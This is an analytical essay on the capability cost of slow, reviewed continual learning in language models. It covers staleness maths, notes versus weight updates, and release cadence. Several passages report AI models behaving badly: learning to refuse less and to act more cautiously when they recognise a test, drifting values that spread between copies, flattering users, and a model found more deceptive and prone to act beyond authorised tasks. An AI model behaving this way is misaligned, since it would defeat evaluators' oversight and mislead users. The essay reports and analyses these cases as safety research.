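# What slow, reviewed continual learning costs in capability, and whether its review gates would last

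## What a review gate delays and how to measure the loss

Continual learning is lasting change in what an AI system knows or does, acquired from experience after its developer has released it. Today's language models do little of this on their own. A developer trains a model, tests it and releases it, and the model then answers users without learning from them. Users get improvements when the next version comes out. A developer who wanted to deliver them sooner could let the model learn from each conversation as it happens. A slower option is to collect the experience, train on it offline, and release the new version only after it passes a review gate, meaning a set of tests or a human decision to approve. Users go without some capability during the delay, and a developer with impatient users and fast rivals may not want to keep accepting that loss.

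### Weights, context and memory

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training sets the weights, and in a frozen model they then stay the same no matter how many people use it. Software can still change the model's answers by putting a document, standing instructions or notes from earlier conversations before the user's question. Text supplied this way is called context, and a store from which the software retrieves it in later conversations is called memory.

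Suppose a programming team wants its assistant to write dates as year, month, day. If someone puts the rule in a file that the software copies into the context of every session, the assistant follows it immediately and stops when the file is deleted. To teach the same rule through the weights, the developer has to prepare training examples that use it, compute how each weight should change to make such output more likely, and apply the changes. Afterwards, no single weight holds the rule. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) emphasizes that anyone can delete a harmful document from a memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The dependable remedy is rollback, a return to an earlier copy of the whole model, which discards the good changes along with the bad.

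Researchers disagree about how much learning requires changing a model's weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena et al., 2026) observes that the field now treats continual learning largely as a problem of managing context. The researcher Steven Byrnes holds nearly the opposite view about the most ambitious kind of learning, in which an AI invents new fields and then builds further fields on them. He doubts that language models can do this at all, but thinks that if they can, they will need continual weight updates, because no context window could hold centuries' worth of unfamiliar, interlocking ideas.

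Writing to the weights quickly has its own weakness. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models from the open Qwen3 family learned twenty facts in sequence, each written into weights that the earlier ones had already altered. The models could easily recite a new fact but had more trouble using it. They answered unseen questions better after training on varied examples than after strict repetition. An offline process may therefore spend part of its time on preparation that makes the learning useful, and a system that updated on each raw remark would skip that preparation.

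Some designs combine the two. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research published one such method in October 2026. Their model holds new information in short-term components while in use, then stops taking input for a scheduled "sleep" that moves the information into its long-term weights. A developer could place a review gate at the end of each sleep.

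### One update cycle

An update cycle is the full loop of collecting data, then training, testing, approving and releasing a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually complete account of one for GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT.

The delay starts when a user presses thumbs-down on a bad answer. The rating waits with others because developers batch feedback, applying it in one update instead of many small ones. One reason to batch is that a single rating is weak evidence. Another is that engineers have several changes under way at once. OpenAI, for example, tests many minor adjustments separately and then combines them into a single candidate model.

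In the next stage, training, the model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers. It then writes its own answers. Reward signals, which can include user ratings, score these answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The candidate now enters the part of the cycle where approval adds time. OpenAI runs it through sets of test questions on mathematics, coding and general chat, and experienced staff spend hours talking to it. Safety evaluations check for direct harms and can block the release. If the model might be among the most capable in existence, OpenAI also tests it for severe risks, and outside testers try to break it. If the results look good, the company gives the candidate to a small number of users and compares their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. The general rollout begins only after this comparison, and took two days for the GPT-4o update of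 April 2025.

OpenAI had made five major updates of this kind in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a much shorter cycle of about five hours for a coding model at the software company Cursor, which runs automated tests before each release.

### Why anyone wants a gate

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the case for a gate with an imaginary coding assistant named CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, offers only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default. Those findings hold until the next version if CodeBot's weights stay frozen. But if the weights change every time a user accepts or rejects a suggestion, by month six the evaluators' report describes a system with different weights from the one in use.

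In the post's thought experiment, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and say they need the code for authorised testing. Many of them are telling the truth. A model that learns from user satisfaction will learn that people who object are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it will refuse less, although nobody set out to attack it. It may also learn to recognise the style of a formal test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere, in which case repeating the old tests would not expose the change. The post describes continual learning at scale in frontier models as some way off. The argument depends only on updates following what users reward and on safety training sitting in the same weights as everything else.

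A deeper worry is value drift, a gradual change in the goals or dispositions a model acts on. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in Subramani and Arike's series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, describes several ways this could happen. Developers can choose training material carefully, but a model that learns on the job learns from whatever it encounters there. People whose employers reward billable hours can become less honest about their time, and such a model might change in the same way. A model that notices a conflict between its goals may also resolve it by reordering them, and if it can store that conclusion, the new order persists after the conversation ends. Where many copies share a memory or weight updates, one copy's conclusion can spread to the rest.

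These are arguments from mechanism and analogy. The essay rates the danger as much greater when updates are unbounded (the model can move any distance from the version that evaluators tested) and when nobody can read them. It also notes that safety training and evaluation now come after a model has acquired its abilities, an advantage testers would lose if the model kept learning in use. Its guess is that, without competitive or regulatory pressure to do otherwise, companies would keep unbounded learners mostly in-house and release fixed snapshots about as often as they can test them thoroughly, which amounts to continual learning behind a gate. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers work by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues in which a model edited some of its own weights, and even these researchers ask that a person approve every model made that way.

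### The retained share

To price the delay, compare three copies of the same system on the same tasks. One never updates, one updates immediately, and one updates after review. The retained share is the part of the immediate system's gain that the delayed system still achieves:

retained share = (delayed − frozen) / (immediate − frozen)

Suppose users bring CodeBot 100 tasks in a month. The frozen copy solves 60, the immediate learner 70 and the delayed learner 67. The retained share is (67 − 60) / (70 − 60) = 0.7, so the delayed learner keeps 70% of the benefit of immediate learning and loses 30% to review.

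The retained share depends on the age of the frozen copy as well as on the delay. If the frozen copy aged another year and solved only 50 of the month's tasks, while the other two still solved 70 and 67, the retained share would rise to 17/20, or 85%, even though the delay would still lose users the same three tasks. A study with a very old baseline will therefore make the loss from delay look small. Memory can lower the share. If a good document search lifted the frozen copy to 66 and did nothing for the others, the retained share would drop to a quarter, again with three tasks lost. Anyone who reports the share should also report the number of tasks lost, and should give all three copies the same memory.

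The ratio can also fall outside the range from zero to one. It can exceed one if the delayed system learns from cleaner batches and outperforms the immediate one, and a harmful update can push it below zero. When immediate learning gains almost nothing, the denominator is so small that random variation determines the result.

### Average staleness

The retained share needs an experiment. Staleness, the gap between the newest data a model has learned from and the moment someone uses it, needs only the calendar. Let a developer close a batch every T days and release the resulting update D days later, with D covering training and tests as well as the approval itself. On the day of release the newest data in the model is already D days old. The gap widens by a day each day until the next release, T days on, by which time it has reached D + T. It then drops back to D and the pattern repeats. Since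 the rise is a straight line, the average lies halfway up:

average staleness = (D + (D + T)) / 2 = D + T/2

With weekly batches and three days of approval, the average lag is 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 days, ranging from 3 to 10. A piece of feedback also waits 6.5 days on average, because it waits about half a week for its batch to close and then three days for approval.

Shortening approval by one day therefore reduces average staleness by one day, while shortening the cycle by one day reduces it by half a day. If each batch has to clear approval before the next one closes, the cycle T cannot be shorter than the approval time D, so average staleness is at least 1.5D, or 4.5 days when approval takes three days.

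Engineers who work on sensors and networks call this quantity the age of information. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) derives the general case, where intervals and delays vary. With a constant delay D and intervals Y, the result reduces to D + E[Y²] / (2E[Y]), where E stands for the average. Because Y is squared, irregular intervals raise average staleness even if the average interval stays the same. For example, with a 3-day delay, a team that closes a batch every 7 days has an average staleness of 6.5 days. If it alternates between 2-day and 12-day intervals, the average rises to about 8.3 days.

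Their survey also shows that past a certain rate, updates queue and arrive old, so the receiver would be better informed if the source sent fewer. A review team with fixed capacity is the same kind of queue, and D grows when batches come in faster than the team can clear them.

Days of staleness also don't measure lost capability. Yates and colleagues describe systems in which the error from old information levels off, and unstable ones in which it grows exponentially. Whether 6.5 days matter depends on how fast the subject changes, and the operators of recommendation and advertising systems have measured the effect of staleness on their own systems.

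### Three ways to lose by waiting

Staleness matters most directly when the world changes before the model is updated. A CodeBot trained in January was not trained on programming libraries released in March, though it can often make up for this by reading their documentation in context.

The loss is harder to see when the delay prevents later learning from building on earlier learning. Corrections to version one are of little use for predicting the mistakes version two will make, and developers often want on-policy data, produced by the same version of the model that they are training. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A developer who insisted on on-policy data would start each collection only after the previous release. If collection takes a week and approval takes three days, each round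 lasts ten days, which allows about 36 rounds a year instead of the 52 possible with no approval delay. If each round opens up possibilities for the next, the shortfall compounds, and neither T nor D measures by how much. The compounding matters only if fast learning accumulates, which we cannot assume. In the experiment by Fan, Liu and colleagues, the best self-made edit raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but every session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

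A review gate also delays fixes for known faults. CodeBot repeats an error on a team's code however often the team corrects it. If only retraining can fix a fault, the fix takes D + T/2 on average to arrive, even when it makes the next batch. With one update every ten weeks, T/2 alone is five weeks. Other remedies are quicker. When OpenAI found that its April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger, it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day, which took around 24 hours.

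That update is also evidence of what a review gate is worth, because it had gone through one. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The test scores looked good and the trial users liked the model. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but no test in the release process measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update.

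In September 2026, OpenAI's review gate stopped a release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company dropped a launch planned for October after internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and prone to act beyond its authorised tasks. The model was also better at completing complex work, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so the decision withheld a gain along with the harm. The wait for a successor was short, with Astra 6.2 released by Thanksgiving, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*.

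A fair comparison should therefore subtract the harm that review prevents. Suppose a good update is worth one unit a day and the gate delays it by three days. One update in twenty is bad, the gate catches four in five of those, and a bad update that slips through stays in use for five days, about as long as OpenAI's did. On average, the gate then loses 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 units of benefit per update and prevents harm equal to 0.05 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 times what a bad update does in a day. It breaks even when a bad update does about 14 times as much harm in a day as a good one does good. Clumsier code suggestions probably wouldn't do that much harm, but a model that has stopped refusing to write malware may easily do so, and some of that damage would outlast any rollback. The retained share doesn't measure such harm at all if the three copies of CodeBot are given only coding tasks.

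## The case that periodic retraining keeps most of the value

How much a user loses while an update waits for approval depends on what else the user can get in the meantime. Several people who follow language models closely think other methods already provide nearly everything that matters. In February 2026 the economist Samuel Hammond wrote that learning from context is almost all a model needs. He saw little to gain from continual learning in the weights so long as companies keep releasing smarter base models, trained for all users, every few months. The same month, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, said he expected notes and context to be good enough and this to become clear within the year.

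Supporters of periodic retraining argue that people can put whatever a model must know today in its context, and that general ability improves with the next release. A lesson trained into one model's weights does not carry over to its successor, so whoever trained it in must either repeat the training or keep using the older model. Fixed weights also don't absorb users' private data. If these claims hold, a developer can delay weight updates for testing and users will hardly notice.

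### Learning without changing the weights

Hammond thinks context can stand in for training because of how models process text. As a model reads, its attention layers, which relate each piece of text to earlier pieces, save intermediate results in the key-value cache. These results alter every later answer, so the model behaves as if its weights had changed, even though they stay fixed. In simple cases, he notes, one attention layer has the same effect as one small training step.

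A toy example shows how. Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts y as w times x. It starts at w = 0 and sees two examples, in which x = 1 goes with y = 2 and x = 2 goes with y = 4. One step of ordinary training, with a step size of 0.2, gives

w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

so for x = 3 the model predicts 6. A simplified attention layer leaves w at zero and stores the two examples instead. When x = 3 arrives, it weights each stored answer by the product of the old x and the new one, and adds the results:

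0.2 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 6

Both calculations contain the same terms in a different order. But the second model loses everything it learned in a session when the cache empties at the end, so something has to carry that learning over to the next session. A real model also needs far more than one training step to learn a difficult skill.

Daniel Paleka, a machine-learning researcher, suggests adapting a model without further training, by giving it a long context and adding any useful feedback to its standing file of instructions. When a section of the file grows long, he would turn it into a skill, a separate file that the model opens only for the work it covers.

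After using two coding models released that February, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, concluded that the lack of continual learning was more tractable than he had realised. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looked through his earlier projects for similar problems. He says it found that a dataset had needed an unobvious preparation step two months before, and planned for that step this time. An engineer might learn this kind of detail over weeks on the job. Ball's claim is weaker than Hammond's and rests on one user's experience.

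Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, made a similar argument the previous August in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. He was answering the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who regards the lack of on-the-job learning as a huge bottleneck to the models' usefulness and gave 2032 as his median date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Lambert argued that language models will not learn as humans do and don't have to. He expected that stronger reasoning, better retrieval and much more context would make them look indistinguishable from continual learners. However, his claim is about the course of AI progress, and a bottleneck that doesn't slow the field could still do considerable harm to a particular firm.

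*When Memories Get Good* gives the fullest account of how notes would cover the wait. After each task the model writes short memories, which stay in its context permanently, and longer documentation, which it can look up. The essay's invented example has a context of one million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and reserves half of it for the task in hand. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill the rest in

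(1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

At that point a new model arrives, inherits the notes and compresses them, and the count starts again. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* equates 128,000 tokens with a 300-page book, so half a million tokens of memories could run to almost 1,200 pages. *When Memories Get Good* treats 10,000 tokens a day as close to a worst case, since most memories could point to a document. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

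Writing useful notes is probably a harder problem than capacity. A model must work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, then guess how that copy will respond to the note. The essay acknowledges that current models do this rather badly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a board-game test that found little evidence of models learning from experience. The essay proposes training for the skill directly. One copy does a task and writes notes, later copies attempt similar and unrelated tasks with those notes in context, and the reward depends on how well all of them do, minus a penalty for length. The unrelated tasks are meant to teach the model when to ignore its notes. The essay offers this as a sketch and reports no experiment.

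Notes also bypass the developer's review gate. The developer tests the weights, but a new line in an instruction file changes the model's behaviour in the next session, and nobody tests the two together unless the user does. If waiting for new weights turns out to sacrifice little capability, part of the reason will be that notes supplied some of the learning in the meantime, without that review.

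### How often a better model arrives

Since 2024, leading AI models have been overtaken quickly. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for even a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the summer of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

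Seven weeks describes the race among developers. A firm would have had to change models 17 times in under two and a half years to stay in front throughout, and most firms won't do that. Someone who stays with one developer sees a slower rhythm. Epoch's data give these dates and scores for Opus, a line of large models from the developer Anthropic:

| Model | Release | Days since previous | Index score |
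|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – | 143.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | 144.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 | 149.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 155.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | 156.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 158.3 |

The average interval between Opus releases is 74 days. OpenAI's main line went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 between August 2025 and April 2026, in four steps averaging 65 days. Both averages are close to the roughly ten weeks between OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o a year earlier, so "every few months" if anything understates how often updates arrive. The Opus interval is still longer than the 50 days in the memory example, so at the essay's heaviest rate of note-taking, the model would run out of room more than three weeks before its successor arrived.

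The steps vary a lot in size. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5 on the index, and Opus 4.7 gained less than a point on Opus 4.6, although Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each of those Opus models is more than ten points wide. Some of the 17 changes of leader may therefore be noise. The longer trend is easier to trust. Epoch estimates that the frontier has gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before, and the Opus line rose 15 points in the year the table covers.

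### What the new model passes on

These gains don't show that anything a model learned from users reached the next model. Developers also improve their models with more computing power, better training methods and new practice tasks, and the index cannot separate the effects of those from the effects of learning in use.

Suppose all three copies of CodeBot move to a better base model that solves ten more of the month's 100 tasks. The frozen, immediate and delayed copies, which solved 60, 70 and 67 tasks, now solve 70, 80 and 77. All three get the new model because a developer that updated its model immediately would release new base models too. The retained share is still 0.7, and the delayed copy still solves three fewer tasks than the immediate one. The loss shrinks only if the new model's general training already covers some of what users would have taught it. If it covers half of those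 lessons, immediate learning adds five tasks instead of ten, delayed learning adds 3.5 instead of seven, and the difference falls to 1.5 tasks.

General training covers a good deal. A new coding model is likely to know popular libraries released since the previous model, and to make fewer of the mistakes that every user corrects. If a firm publishes its documentation, the next model may even learn it.

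Developers can also train the next model on the experience itself. Steven Byrnes claims that the most ambitious kind of learning cannot work this way. One reader disagreed, imagining a million copies of a model that each gather a week of experience, all of which goes into training the next model a month later. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a more modest scheme, in which Anthropic collects successful sessions from its coding tool and trains a new model on them each month. The post grants that this might produce very powerful coding agents but denies that it would be continual learning. Users have less reason to care about the name than about whose lessons survive when the sessions are pooled. A mistake that thousands of firms correct will show up clearly in the training data, but one firm's unusual way of closing its accounts may appear in only a handful of sessions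 among millions.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel accepts that it makes sense to build common skills, such as using a browser, once in training instead of again for each company. But he thinks people underrate how much of most jobs requires skills specific to a company and its situation, and he sees no robust, efficient way for AI to learn them. In his later essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he accuses the developers of throwing away their most valuable data.

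*When Memories Get Good* gives a partial answer by separating information from intelligence and leaving only intelligence to the next release. Information about a particular employer goes into notes, which pass to the new model as plain text. This works well for the location of a folder or a client's preference for German, but Patel's own example is harder. He wants an AI video editor that after six months understands his taste, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. A model could write some of this down, but even the human editor couldn't put all of it into words. I doubt anyone knows what share can be written down, and much of the disagreement between Patel and his critics depends on that.

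Even a good note may be interpreted differently by a different model. The essay reports that Claude ignored an irrelevant note about apples at the start of its context, while Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, always brought it up. This is one person's observation, but it suggests that a firm should retest its notes whenever it changes models.

### The cost of doing it again

Mowshowitz's sharpest point is that a better base model appears every few months without the lessons an owner has trained into the old one's weights, so the owner has to train them in again or stay one model behind. *When Memories Get Good* adds that giving each user different weights costs more to run, because the provider loses some of the savings from processing many users' requests together on the same weights.

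The dilemma is real, but starting over is less work than it sounds because the owner keeps the training examples and can run them through the new model. Suppose a firm needs three weeks to retrain and test, and a new base model arrives every 74 days. The firm can keep using its old adapted model until the new one is ready, which means going without the general improvement for 21 of every 74 days, or 28% of the time. Or it can switch at once and go without what its adapted model had learned for those three weeks. A sensible firm picks the smaller loss. Staying a full model behind would leave it about three index points lower on average at the pace of the Opus line, and adapted weights could easily gain a firm with unusual work more than that on its own tasks.

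Examples collected from the old model's mistakes may teach the new model less, because the new model makes different mistakes. And if retraining takes nearly as long as the interval between releases, the adapted model will be ready just as its base model is about to become obsolete. The replacement argument is therefore strongest against slow, expensive adaptation by individual customers. It is much weaker against a developer that updates its own shared model every day, since the developer can train the successor on the same data.

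Mowshowitz says that learning in the weights would be a big deal if someone did it properly, and he regards notes mainly as a substitute for it. Hammond sketches how the two might be combined. A system would use the key-value cache as short-term memory, then compile its contents into a small change to the weights, so that the next session starts with an empty cache and a slightly different model. Developers could check the updated model against the old one before using it. *When Memories Get Good* similarly observes that periodic retraining becomes functionally identical to continual learning if the interval between releases shrinks to an hour.

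### Privacy

Hammond also argues that relying on context avoids the difficult privacy problems of models that form lasting memories of users' data. Much of this advantage comes from storing the data outside the model's weights. A file of notes about a client is also a lasting record, but its owner can read it, keep it separate from other clients' files and delete it. Periodic retraining on users' conversations puts their contents into shared weights, just as immediate training would. Waiting gives the developer time to filter out names and secrets first, but this protects only the information the filter catches.

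A hospital that keeps its records out of training protects its patients, but the next base model then learns nothing from the hospital's experience. This weakens the case that periodic retraining keeps most of the value of learning. Pooling customers' experience would keep more of that value, but only from customers willing to share it.

### If releases slow down

Hammond's argument depends, as he says, on companies releasing smarter models every few months. They have done so for only about two and a half years. Someone who adopted GPT-4 at its release waited about a year for a model that beat it on the index, and for that whole time the much weaker models of 2023 would have had to rely on notes.

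If releases slowed, general ability would stop improving and notes would pile up. In the memory example, a 180-day gap between releases at the heavier rate would require 1.8 million tokens of space, but only 500,000 are available. The model would have to move most of its notes into documentation and judge correctly when to look them up. At the lighter rate, the notes would need only 180,000 tokens and would fit.

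Review itself may slow releases. A gate can cancel a release entirely, as it did in September 2026 when, by Rai's account, OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. A gate that only delays releases can also have a large effect. Suppose a developer that updates every 74 days adds 60 days of testing and cannot start the next cycle until the tests finish. The approval delay D grows by 60 days, and the interval T grows from 74 to 134 days, so average staleness, D + T/2, rises by 90 days. A record of new models every ten weeks would then not justify the longer review.

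## The case that some learning cannot wait for review

Dwarkesh Patel compares a model with an employee who has had six months in the job, and concludes that a model that cannot learn on the job is worth far less than its initial abilities suggest. Steven Byrnes makes the more ambitious claim that no amount of note-taking could support some inventions. Neither argues against review gates, but if learning is as valuable as they think, delaying it could sacrifice a lot of capability.

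### The employee who never improves

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, estimates that he spent over a hundred hours trying to make language models useful to his podcast. He asked them to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and write essays with him passage by passage. These short, text-only tasks should suit a language model, yet he scored the models five out of ten. A new human assistant might do no better at first, but his video editors became extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. He could only keep rewriting the models' instructions, so he went on paying a person.

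To show why instructions fall short, he imagines saxophone lessons in which no student learns to play, however good the teacher's notes become. Each student tries once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to a new student, who has never held the instrument and must play Charlie Parker from them.

In an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel concludes from this that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have gone away if AI progress had stopped in June 2025. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that existing methods would still automate white-collar work within five years because developers can easily collect data on each task, which in effect assumes that offline training would be enough.

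Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that simple fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) with a little reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would probably solve the podcast tasks, but companies hadn't made it an easy feature to use. He also thought models learn worse than people because they judge their own work less reliably and get less out of each example. Faster updates fix neither problem. An editor's remarks over five hours may amount to a dozen sentences, and a model that needs thousands of examples will learn little from them however soon it trains.

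Patel mainly compares an assistant that learns with one that never does. He may well be right that the difference, which is the denominator of the retained share, is large. How much of it a delayed assistant would lose is a separate question. With weekly batches and three days of approval, an AI editor would work on average from what an immediate learner knew 6.5 days earlier. After six months in the job, this lag hardly matters, provided that weekly training teaches as much as immediate training would.

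By September 2026, Patel's team had an AI agent working as a producer. According to a sponsor's advertisement published with Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the agent reads the transcript of each rough cut and matches Patel's notes to the moments they refer to, using a stored file. A human editor still posts the rough cut.

### Thirty-three rounds against one

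A saxophonist's second attempt builds on what she learned from the first. If a model learns the same way, the number of update rounds matters as well as the delay. A five-hour update cycle, like the one Jackson and colleagues describe at Cursor, allows about 33 rounds in the time a weekly cycle takes to complete one.

Suppose CodeBot makes ten kinds of error on a team's code. If all ten are visible from the first day, one weekly update can correct them together, and the team waits a week at most. But one error often prevents another from showing, as when a program crashes at its first fault and never reaches the second. If each update removes one error and exposes the next, clearing all ten takes 50 hours on the five-hour cycle and ten weeks on the weekly cycle.

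The loss then depends on how long the team keeps using CodeBot. Count one unit of benefit for every week the team works free of one of the errors, and ignore approval time:

| Period | Five-hour cycle | Weekly cycle | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 weeks | 38 | 6 | 16% |
| First 26 weeks | 258 | 205 | 79% |
| First 52 weeks | 518 | 465 | 90% |

The weekly learner catches up because the list of errors is finite. If a team started an unfamiliar project every month, its results would stay close to those in the top row of the table, and it would lose most of the benefit.

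The chain also assumes that five hours of use provide enough data for a correction. A five-hour batch holds only about 1/33 of a week's feedback. Suppose a weekly batch makes CodeBot 1% better. If the gain is proportional to the amount of data, each short round adds 1/33 of 1%, and a week of them gives

(1 + 0.01/33)³³ ≈ 1.01005

or 1.005%, which is practically the same. Rounds that build on each other are therefore not enough. Small batches must also teach more than their proportional share, which they could do if most of a large batch repeats the same few complaints. If the gain grows with the square root of the data, each short round adds 0.01/√33, or 0.17%, and the week gives

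(1 + 0.01/√33)³³ ≈ 1.059

or 5.9%, nearly six times as much as the single weekly update. The opposite can happen too. If a small batch is mostly noise, 33 rounds may achieve less than one. Only experiments that vary how often a model is refreshed can settle which case applies.

There is some evidence that experience accumulates. Harrington and colleagues gave eight learning methods the same small model and trained it on software tools, then financial questions, then biology. A method that rewrites the model's instructions improved on the financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It trained the model's weights while pulling each new version's answers towards those of the previous version. In a further test, agents worked in an environment that their own earlier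 actions had changed. Written playbooks and weight training both helped at every chain length, although success still fell as chains grew longer. The experiment compared learning methods, so it doesn't show whether more frequent rounds of learning would have helped more.

More rounds also bring more chances of damage. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training suddenly overwrites what a network knew. Researchers first saw it over 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent's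 approximations of it need continuous updating. The claim is plausible, but they have a product to build, and they don't say how often updates are needed, which depends on how quickly the world changes.

Many rounds of learning may produce no gain. Fan, Liu and colleagues ran an experiment in which a model edited its own weights. The Rio Times counts two clear gains in eight reported sessions. The model withdrew its edit in five of them.

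### Inventing whole fields

Byrnes is thinking about learning that never ends, unlike the ten errors, which eventually run out. In a passage quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, he compares this learning to what humanity did between 30,000 BC and today, and the AI would have to do it without human input.

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes separates keeping track of information from building knowledge, by which he means new ways of understanding the world. He argues that no system of notes could give a 15-year-old what she would gain from twenty years spent becoming an expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. He then imagines sealing a datacentre full of geniuses for the equivalent of 100 years. He expects that human geniuses would emerge with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but that language models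 with frozen weights would not. He thinks such models could not criticise or extend even one truly unfamiliar field after reading a giant textbook on it, though he allows that future models might match what the geniuses could do in a minute.

Byrnes thinks a model could not do without weight updates by learning to imitate the process of learning. A person who studies for years keeps changing the connections in her brain, and a frozen model would have to reproduce the effect of those changes with fixed weights. He says the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to run them. A model can imitate someone who has spent a month studying an existing branch of mathematics because its training data already contained the subject, but it cannot imitate the studying itself in a way that would carry over to years spent building a new branch.

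One reader added that language models pass text through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can carry out only about that many learning steps in sequence, however long the context. Another reader cited an experiment in which a frozen agent seemed to improve on the learner it had imitated. After an exchange with Byrnes, he conceded that he had misread the graph, but he still thought related work showed frozen agents learning unfamiliar tasks.

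If Byrnes is right, notes cannot replace weight updates for this kind of work, but his argument leaves open how soon an update must reach users. AlphaZero, one of his examples, is a game-playing program that improves by playing a million games against itself. A developer can run all of those games in private and review only the finished program. The sealed datacentre is a more extreme case, since its learners could build on one another's ideas for a century without releasing anything. Reviewing a system only before release would delay public access without interfering with its learning. However, evaluators would then face a system very different from anything they had tested before, and the developer's staff would have been exposed to it throughout.

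A review gate holds a learner back more if the learner has to test its ideas in the outside world. The safety essay suggests that limited updates may be enough for most learning on the job, while mathematics or cancer research might require weight updates with no fixed limit. But a cancer trial takes far longer than a week to produce results, so a week of review would add little delay. Feedback in mathematics comes much faster, but a developer can check proofs without releasing the model.

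Byrnes's claim therefore has little to do with ordinary work. A video editor, for example, learns one person's taste and one channel's audience, using skills that many people already have. Byrnes also doubts that language models can do open-ended learning at all, so his case for updating their weights applies only if he is wrong about that.

### Repairs that arrive late

Review also has a drawback for safety, because it holds back repairs as well as harmful updates. When a model misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw, continual learning could let the developer quickly train it to handle that situation properly. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists this as a possible benefit and suggests that it could be more robust than the usual remedy of rewriting the model's standing instructions.

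Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 conversations and has a million conversations a day, so 100 are harmful. If updates are weekly and the average delay before a repair is 6.5 days, 650 harmful conversations happen before it arrives. If updates come every ten weeks and need two weeks of testing and approval, the average delay is 49 days and the number rises to 4,900. A cycle of a few hours would keep it below 100.

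Rolling back to an earlier version avoids much of the harm from waiting for review when the last update caused the fault. It doesn't help when every earlier version has the same fault, or when the fault appears only because people have begun using the model in a new way. The developer can still change the model's instructions, block certain requests, or give urgent repairs a shorter review than ordinary improvements. The argument for faster learning is strongest when none of these measures works.

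A quick repair can also do harm. Researchers don't understand well how training on one behaviour affects others, so a patch that fixes the reported fault may create another, which a rushed test is less likely to find. If a model can unlearn a bad habit in five hours, it can also pick up a new one in that time. The essay cautions that methods that teach a model new abilities quickly may not teach it good behaviour equally well.

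### What has to be learned within hours

Some lessons have to take effect immediately. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites them and shows it the result, and its next suggestions are good. The model learns this in context, and he minds losing the improvement when the session ends. He found that even with a summary of the session, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Better notes could fix this without new training.

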